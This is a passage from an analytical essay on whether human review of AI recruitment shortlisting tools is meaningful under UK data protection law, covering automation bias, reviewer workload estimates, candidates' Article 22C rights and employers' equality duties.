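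According to Green, these policies also shift blame from managers to staff. After Detroit police arrested a man over an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The claim about harm is harder to test than the claim about reviewers. Green supports it with examples, which can't show how many agencies would have turned a tool down if they couldn't promise a human check. The claim is still plausible in hiring. A vendor that has never measured how many good applicants its tool rejects can still reassure an employer by saying that a recruiter makes the final decision.

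Green concludes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first explain in writing why the task suits an algorithm and show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. If people will oversee the tool, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so, from experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

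In Green's scheme, how much the algorithm should do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Checking for a lorry licence needs little discretion, so a reliable tool could do nearly all of it. Shortlisting usually needs more, because employers want to weigh unusual careers and conflicting strengths. Green's default would then be for a human to decide, even if the tool is trustworthy, and to use the algorithm only if tests show that it improves the result. Private employers can run these tests, although they have no city council to approve their plans.

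### Who gets the blame

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) had already described how a person can take the blame for a system they barely control. Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. One case is border control, where an EU guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, the same time that the recruiter in the example has for each name. Wagner's seven signs of quasi-automation include too little time, too little information, too much personal liability and rarely disagreeing with the machine, though rare disagreement can also mean that the machine is good.

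In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, news reports blamed the operators. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault. A recruiter who approved a discriminatory shortlist in ten minutes could be in a similar position if a manager had set that time limit and another department had bought the tool.

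### The case for repairing review

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, agrees with much of this criticism but thinks better design can help. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair.

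The EDPS doesn't treat review as a fix for bad tools. Like Green, it recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation starts using a system. It would also reject some systems outright, including emotion recognition in recruitment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to expect from better review once a tool has been approved.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise policymakers for "carelessly placing a human in the loop". They recommend deciding what the person is there to do and regulating the person and machine as one system. In shortlisting, a recruiter who is there to catch misread CVs needs to see each CV beside the data the software extracted from it. A recruiter judging qualities the tool can't measure needs the cover letter and perhaps shouldn't see the tool's score. If the employer only wants someone to answer for the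 result, it should probably choose the manager who bought the tool.

### Judging first and hiding the rank

One common proposal is for the recruiter to read an application and record a view before seeing the score. Green calls this promising and cites experiments in which it improved decisions. The EDPS describes its use in radiology, but neither source gives the size of the improvement.

Judging first also produces evidence of how much the scores influence reviewers. Suppose a recruiter changes 30 verdicts after seeing the scores, and 29 of the changes bring the verdict into line with the tool. The employer then knows that the scores strongly influence the recruiter, which it could not learn from an ordinary log of approvals. It still has to find out whether the changes were improvements.

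The main objection is that someone has to read every application before the tool can help. Recruiters may also become attached to a mistaken first impression. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were already too ready to overrule the better tool, and recording a view beforehand might make them even readier to do so. Others may abandon a sound first impression once they see the score, like the assessor in the Dutch regulator's leadership example.

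Hiding the rank goes further, since the recruiter reads applications without seeing the tool's grade or order. The evidence for this is indirect. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants closely copied the tool's racial bias, which they couldn't have done without seeing its recommendations.

Removing the grades from a list of 50 would achieve little, because the recruiter would still know that the tool had picked everyone on it. To hide the tool's choices, the employer would have to mix these applications with the other 950 in random order. Hiding the tool's assessments would also withhold information that may be useful, such as the AI interview reports that seemed to help recruiters in Aka and colleagues' smaller experiment. A reasonable compromise is to show recruiters what the candidate wrote or said first, then reveal the grade.

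### Reasons, workload and samples

If recruiters must explain only their disagreements with the AI, agreeing is less work. The European Data Protection Supervisor may add to this problem by suggesting that reviewers might have to explain why they reject an output, without asking them to explain why they accept one. An employer could require a reason in both cases, but at 30 seconds each, 1,000 reasons would take eight hours and 20 minutes.

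The argument for requiring recruiters to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI is based on logic rather than trials. This rule removes an incentive to agree, but it doesn't make recruiters think, because they can paste "does not meet criteria" 950 times. A better rule would require one fact from the application, such as "two years of payroll work; the job needs five". The recruiter would normally have to open the file to write that, and a manager could later check whether it was true.

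An employer can also cap the number of cases per hour. Unlike a minimum time for each file, a cap lets a recruiter spend ten seconds on an obvious case and five minutes on a difficult one. The evidence comes from other fields. Wagner cites research on self-driving cars in which people needed about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. The EDPS cites an aviation paper noting that time pressure can worsen automation bias. These findings support giving people more time, but they don't show whether 20 or 60 applications an hour is the right limit.

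A cap on how many applications a recruiter reviews per hour also needs to replace any targets that conflict with it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many didn't check them properly, partly because managers had set targets for the number of notices. A recruiter limited to 40 applications an hour will probably exceed the limit if meeting a deadline requires 100.

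Reviewing a sample of rejected candidates takes less work than reviewing all of them. The EDPS warns that organisations usually sample decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already be done, and that people outside the sample get no protection. An employer can avoid the first problem by checking the sample before it sends rejection emails, but most applicants will still be outside the sample.

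Suppose the tool has wrongly rejected ten of the 950, and a recruiter reads 100 of them at random. The recruiter has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the ten, but on average will find only about one. If that case leads the employer to look for a pattern, such as the tool misreading foreign qualifications, the sample may help the others. If the recruiter just adds that person to the list, the other nine stay rejected. The EDPS therefore recommends feeding the findings back into the system and taking larger samples where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

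### Training and protection for reviewers

The EDPS says training works best if it includes real examples of the system's mistakes. It cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. A recruiter, for example, could spend an hour reviewing 20 past applications that the tool had misjudged. Green agrees that training helps with some aspects of automation bias, but cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

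General experience isn't enough to protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Explaining the tool's output isn't enough either. In another experiment, with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations about antidepressants significantly reduced accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

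In one hiring trial, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between ideas such as race and status, before they screened CVs. Taking the test made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes. The result is encouraging for an exercise that takes minutes, but it doesn't show that people became better at noticing a tool's mistakes.

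Even good training fails if managers punish people for using it. The EDPS reports that local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Wagner suggests learning from aviation, where EU rules call for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for decisions that match their experience and training but still act on gross negligence and deliberate violations. A recruiter who reinstated a candidate for a sensible reason would not be punished even if the candidate did badly.

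The argument for protecting reviewers is based on reasoning and a comparison with aviation. Protection does not ensure good decisions, since American judges are free to disagree with risk scores and often use that freedom badly. Employers should protect recruiters who disagree with the shortlist in individual cases, but check their decisions overall for patterns such as reinstating men more often than women.

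### The 1,000 applications in 40 staff hours

Suppose the employer in the example gives two recruiters 40 hours between them instead of ten minutes, and 200 of the 1,000 applicants lack a licence or meet some other fixed ground for exclusion. Software can reject those 200 under a rule that a person set, leaving 800 applicants. The ICO's draft guidance doesn't treat such rejections as the software's own decisions.

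The recruiters divide the 800 applications and read them in random order, without names or grades, at no more than 40 an hour. For each one, they record a yes or no and one fact that supports it. The software then shows its score. If the score conflicts with the recruiter's decision, the other recruiter reads the application without seeing either. The two recruiters then compare the strongest 100 candidates, this time with the scores and the material they were based on, and choose 50. Before any emails go out, they swap and reread 40 rejections that were consistent with the software's scores.

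| Task | Amount of work | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the tool's past mistakes | 2 recruiters, 2 hours each | 4 hours |
| First reading, without the score | 800 applications, 90 seconds each | 20 hours |
| Second reading where recruiter and tool disagree | 120 applications (an assumed 15%), 3 minutes each | 6 hours |
| Comparing the strongest candidates | 100 applications, 4 minutes each | 6 hours 40 minutes |
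| Rereading a sample of agreed rejections | 40 applications, 3 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Total | | 38 hours 40 minutes |

The new process takes 232 times as long as the old one, or about 46 minutes per interview place. The tool no longer saves the employer any reading. It serves as a second opinion that directs extra attention to cases where a recruiter may have made a mistake.

To estimate the benefit, suppose the tool wrongly rejected 20 strong candidates among the 800. Under the old process, all 20 get a rejection email. If the first reader recognises 70% of them and the second reader backs 70% of those, about ten reach the final comparison. Both percentages are guesses, and the second may be too low or too high, depending on how similar the recruiters' tastes are.

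A shorter process would find almost as many strong candidates. With ten hours, a recruiter could spend two minutes each on the 50 shortlisted candidates, the 100 ranked just below them and a random 100 of the other 650, and have more than an hour and a half left for training. If eight of the 20 strong candidates were just below the shortlist, the recruiter would read about ten of the 20 and recognise about seven. But if all 20 were much further down, because the tool had ranked people with unusual careers far too low, the recruiter would recognise only about two.

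So with eight of the 20 just below the line, spending the extra 29 hours recovers about three more strong candidates, and the gain would be smaller if more of the 20 were just below it. An employer that cares only about the quality of its shortlist might reasonably spend that time on better interviews. In its checklist, the EDPS (2026) also accepts that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, with lighter checks for less risky processing.

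The extra hours matter much more under UK law, which applies a different test. The ten-hour process leaves 550 applications that nobody has read. The ICO wants meaningful human involvement for "every candidate, not just those who score highly", so those 550 rejections would still be solely automated, however good the sampling was.

The 40-hour process would probably meet the UK demand. A trained person reads each of the 800 applications before anything takes effect, can say yes or no, and records why. Because the first reading happens without the score, the employer can also show that a rejection didn't rest on profiling alone. The weak point is the 90 seconds, which is 15 times as long as recruiters took for a first decision in the study by TheLadders but may be too short for an application with a long work history or a video interview. A recruiter tired after 300 applications may also start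 writing reasons without reading, so the employer should check some of the reasons against the files.

Green would still want evidence that the new procedure works before the employer relies on it. The employer could test it by randomly assigning recruiters to review a few hundred old applications with known errors, using either the old or the new procedure. If recruiters using the new procedure caught no more errors than the others, the employer would have met a legal requirement without improving its shortlist.

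The process also becomes impractical as the number of applicants grows. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls involvement in every decision "a high bar", particularly for organisations with many applications. In the larger experiment by Aka and colleagues, 34,493 people applied for one engineering post. The first reading alone would take one person 862 hours, or nearly 22 weeks of full-time work. Few employers would pay for that, and the rest would have to treat most of their rejections as automated.

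## What employers owe candidates under either answer

A UK employer that can't read every application can still use a shortlisting tool lawfully. The ICO says the employer can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and give candidates the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR.

An employer can automate some stages and not others, for example by automating the first sift and having people decide after interviews. But the ICO expects any human involvement within a stage to cover all the candidates.

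### Why admitting automation now costs less

Before 5 February 2026, an employer needed one of three exceptions to reject candidates automatically. The ICO considers two of them, consent and contract, unlikely to be an appropriate basis for handling personal information in most recruitment. An employer that admitted to automated rejections could therefore have been admitting to a breach.

The ICO explains that employers can now rely on almost any of the ordinary lawful bases for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, an employer has to identify a legitimate purpose, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that candidates' interests don't outweigh it. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so a candidate rejected by software in January 2026 can still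 rely on the old rule.

If 48 of the 950 rejected applicants (5%) ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 16 hours, compared with nearly 39 for a process in which recruiters read everything. Open automation takes less time until about 116 people, or 12% of those rejected, ask for a review. This estimate leaves out the work of setting up the explanations and the appeal process.

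The ten-minute approval is still the least burdensome option if the employer can pass it off as meaningful, because the employer then owes candidates no safeguards. The 2025 Act eased the burden on employers who admit automation but did not add to the consequences of denying it. Employers may also worry about their reputation. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement.

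Some employers will deny it in good faith. Participants in an ICO roundtable said employers won't provide safeguards if they aren't sure whether their review is meaningful.

### What a rejected candidate can ask for

Suppose one of the 950 is a payroll clerk with seven years' experience. The job needs five, but the tool misread the dates on her CV and counted only two.

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the employer to give the candidate information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, explains what each involves.

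The employer has to give her information about her own case, not just repeat its privacy notice, the general statement of how it uses applicants' data. It should tell her which factors contributed to the decision, whether it involved profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced it. When it tells her the result, it should also explain how to challenge the decision. She can see the mistake if she learns that the software counted two years of payroll work, but not if she learns only that she scored 71 and the cut-off was 78.

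Employers worry that explanations will help candidates game the system. The ICO accepts that they have to balance explanation against that risk, but says the information need not be complex or make gaming possible. Publishing a list of phrases that raise the score might help candidates game the tool, but telling the clerk how many years it counted would not.

Making representations means giving her side of the story, including any information the employer missed. She could send a clearer CV or a letter from her current employer.

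A candidate can also ask for human intervention, in which a person reviews the decision and may change it. Meaningful human involvement, by contrast, happens before a decision takes effect and keeps it outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO expects much the same quality from both, and the reviewer should look at the original CV as well as anything the candidate has added. Random spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard, because the candidate must be able to start the review herself.

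Finally, the employer must give her a way to contest the decision. The ICO says little about how this differs from asking for a review, and it notes that people may exercise all three rights at once. A short email pointing out the wrong dates and asking someone to look again would probably cover all three.

The employer must act without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it has to explain why. Even one month is too long if the interviews are in two weeks. In its older recruitment guidance, the ICO told employers to correct errors quickly enough to avoid unfairly eliminating a candidate. An employer could do this by keeping a few interview slots free until the first appeals arrive.

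A wrong shortlist is also harder to correct than a wrong loan refusal, because candidates compete for places. If the clerk should have ranked 30th, the employer has to offer a 51st interview or withdraw somebody else's.

The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of its recruitment report, describes employers that provided only part of this. One used a chatbot for screening interviews and told candidates about their right to human intervention, but had no method for handling requests. Another had an online form for contesting decisions, but linked to it only from a privacy notice that it never pointed candidates to. A third listed candidates' rights in its privacy policy, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but said only that screening "may be automated" and told candidates nothing about the decisions on their own applications.

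### Health, ethnicity and other special category data

Open automation is much harder to justify if the decision uses special category data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. Article 22B allows it in two situations. In the first, the candidate has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. In the second, the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the employer also has a reason of substantial public interest.

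Most private employers would struggle to meet either condition. Consent must be freely given, and a candidate who thinks she won't get the job if she refuses has little real choice. A firm's wish to hire faster is hardly a substantial public interest.

An employer might also use this kind of data without meaning to collect it. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), the restrictions apply even to small amounts. They also cover information a system infers, correctly or not, if the employer intends the inference or treats people differently because of it. ICO audits have found recruitment tools that inferred gender or ethnicity from names or application text.

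A CV may mention a union post or a year off for cancer treatment, and a language model that reads the whole text could take either into account. The employer could argue that it did not base its decision on such a detail because the model ignored it, but it would need evidence of that. It would be safer to remove such details before scoring, or to have a person make those decisions.

### The software that was 99.9% accurate

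The ICO's older guidance includes an example of how an appeal process should work. A financial firm gets 20,000 applications for graduate jobs and buys software to reject people who don't meet the minimum criteria. The firm makes enquiries and is satisfied that the software is 99.9% accurate. The ICO calculates that the software is likely to reject 20 suitable candidates. The firm accepts this error rate on the condition that candidates can challenge the result.

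An accuracy of 99.9% implies 20 errors in 20,000 decisions, but all 20 are wrongly eliminated candidates only if the software never lets an unsuitable person through. If it wrongly eliminated 12 people and wrongly let eight through, it would still be 99.9% accurate.

Accuracy also doesn't show how likely the software is to reject a suitable candidate. Twenty wrongful rejections would affect 0.2% of suitable candidates if 10,000 applicants met the criteria, but 10% if only 200 did. If only 20 did, software that rejected every applicant would be 99.9% accurate. The firm should therefore ask the vendor what share of suitable candidates the tool rejects.

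Few hiring tools are likely to be that accurate. The better tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment was right about 85% of the time, which would mean about 3,000 errors in 20,000 decisions. But it was assessing mathematical ability, which is harder than checking for a degree.

Wrongly rejected candidates also have to discover the mistake. The ICO suggests telling all candidates that the software removes only people who don't meet the criteria, so that anyone who does meet them can object. This works well if the criterion is a particular class of degree, because graduates know which class they got.

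But Article 22C may not apply to the simplest of these cases, because the ICO doesn't count a rejection based on a "kill question" as an automated decision. Candidates may therefore have no right under this article to contest the errors they can most easily spot. The safeguards do apply if the software infers from a CV whether the person qualifies.

Telling candidates the criteria is much less useful when the tool produces a fit score. Candidates can't know whether they are among the 50 most adaptable of 1,000 applicants, and an explanation such as "low adaptability" is hard to dispute.

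If each of the 20 had a 5% chance of appealing, one would appeal on average, and there would be a 36% chance that none did. If clear explanations raised the chance to 50%, about ten would appeal. Reviewers would also have to pick out the justified appeals from the rest. If 10,000 rejected people each had a 5% chance of appealing, the firm would get about 500 appeals, perhaps one of them justified. After turning down the first 200, a reviewer might stop reading properly, and then the appeal wouldn't be a meaningful review either.

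### When the review was meaningful

Suppose a recruiter reads the payroll clerk's application, gives some weight to the tool's low score and rejects her. If that review was meaningful, Article 22C doesn't apply, so she has no right under it to an explanation, a second look or a way to contest the result, even if the score decided the outcome. For a similar reason, the driver whom Uber had interviewed got no explanation in the Amsterdam litigation.

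There is some case for this rule, because candidates rejected by people have never had a right to these safeguards, and the ICO describes meaningful human involvement as a safeguard itself. But a wrong score can mislead a recruiter even when they consider the application properly.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that public law can fill part of this gap when the decision-maker is a public authority. Huq writes about what the legal scholar Oliver Butler calls augmented decision-making, in which AI assists a human decision-maker instead of replacing them. Typically, the system makes a recommendation or an initial classification, which an official reviews and acts on.

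Public law generally expects officials to exercise their own discretion. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) argues that the rule against delegating this discretion developed in the 1940s, has since become permissive, and faces serious challenges from algorithms. Huq relies instead on the duty to inquire, which comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside.

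Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old one.

When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He thought the minister had not informed himself adequately, because the minister had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

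Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should inquire into the system as well as the individual case. The official needs a reasonable basis for thinking the system is reliable and suits the task, and a stronger one the more the decision depends on it. For example, a benefits official who acts on fraud warnings might need to know how often those warnings are wrong. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly advises councils to be able to explain the origin, relevance and quality of important inputs.

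A court won't intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court held that the authority decides what to investigate, unless no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that the decision is irrational without it. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

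Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, the system's reliability becomes central information. He may be right if the authority never asked about reliability. It is less clear what a court would do if an official had asked the vendor, been told "99.9%" and made no further enquiries.

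Anyone who wants to bring such a case must also know that AI was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware of this. The Tameside duty would probably help few job applicants anyway, because it doesn't bind private employers and courts usually treat a public body's ordinary staffing decisions as private employment matters.

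### Duties that apply whoever decides

Private employers have other duties that don't depend on whether a person or software made the decision. Under the Equality Act 2010, they must not discriminate when choosing whom to interview. If a tool puts women at a particular disadvantage, for example, the employer must show that using it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A recruiter's careful review doesn't excuse the employer if the shortlist is still discriminatory. The employer must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates, such as offering an alternative to a timed game.

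Public bodies must also consider equality when they design their policies. Sanchez-Graells, in *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, quotes a warning that this Public Sector Equality Duty doesn't bind the private sector. A private employer can therefore more easily put off checking for bias until somebody complains, but a single rejected candidate can rarely see a pattern across 1,000 applications. Many of the employers that spoke to the ICO hadn't fully considered whether their results were biased.

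In its older guidance, the ICO also says that employers must assess the data protection risks in writing before they use automation to make or support recruitment decisions. Some of the employers it spoke to had not completed this assessment, and many of the assessments it reviewed lacked required content.

| What the candidate gets | If the decision was automated | If human involvement was meaningful |
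|---|---|---|
| General information about how the employer uses their data | Yes, including the logic behind automated decisions | Yes |
| An explanation of their own result | Yes | No right under Article 22C |
| Human review on request and a way to contest the result | Yes | Only if the employer offers it |
| A copy of their personal data, normally including any score | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
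| Protection for special category data | Article 22B as well as the general rules | The general rules |
| Protection from discrimination, and reasonable adjustments | Yes | Yes |

Candidates can get around part of the gap by using their right to a copy of their data. The payroll clerk could ask for hers, find the wrong dates and have them corrected. But she would have to think of asking, and the employer wouldn't have to reconsider her application.

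### Whether an appeal protects candidates better than a nominal review

For an employer with thousands of applicants, openly automating the shortlist and offering a working appeal probably protects candidates better than a nominal review. If a recruiter approves the shortlist in ten minutes and the employer calls that a human decision, a rejected candidate gets neither an explanation nor a second look, and she may assume that somebody read her CV and judged it too weak. If the employer is open about the automation and offers an appeal, she can find any error and ask the employer to correct it.

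The main objection is that few people appeal. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision, and the regulator could not explain why. Candidates may have accepted the result, applied elsewhere or worried about annoying a possible future employer. Many also had no clear information about a right to challenge the decision, so the low number of challenges is weak evidence of how many candidates would appeal if every rejection email explained the decision and linked to an appeal form.

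Appeals may already be growing more common. DLA Piper's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, reports that candidates increasingly exercise their data protection rights, often with AI-generated requests. If an appeal takes a minute to write, far more than 5% of rejected candidates might submit one. Reviewers would find more mistakes, but they would also have more weak appeals to read.

More seriously, appeals mainly help people who understand what happened and feel able to object. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) describes ICO-commissioned focus groups with 33 job seekers. Participants reported a limited understanding of how automated decisions work, and wanted to know when employers use them and how the results are reached. Someone applying for a first job may be less likely than an experienced manager to challenge a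 wrong score.

Employers can use appeals to find errors that affect other candidates. The ICO advises them to monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, because frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. If the clerk's appeal shows that the tool misreads a particular date format, the employer can rescore everyone who used that format, including those who didn't appeal. The employer still needs to test the tool for errors that candidates can't see, such as an unfairly low personality score.

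An employer can offer an appeal even when it believes its review was meaningful. Two of the employers that spoke to the ICO offered appeals as a general way of handling disputes. An employer that also explained each decision to the candidate would have much less to fix if the ICO or a court later found that its recruiters had been rubber-stamping.
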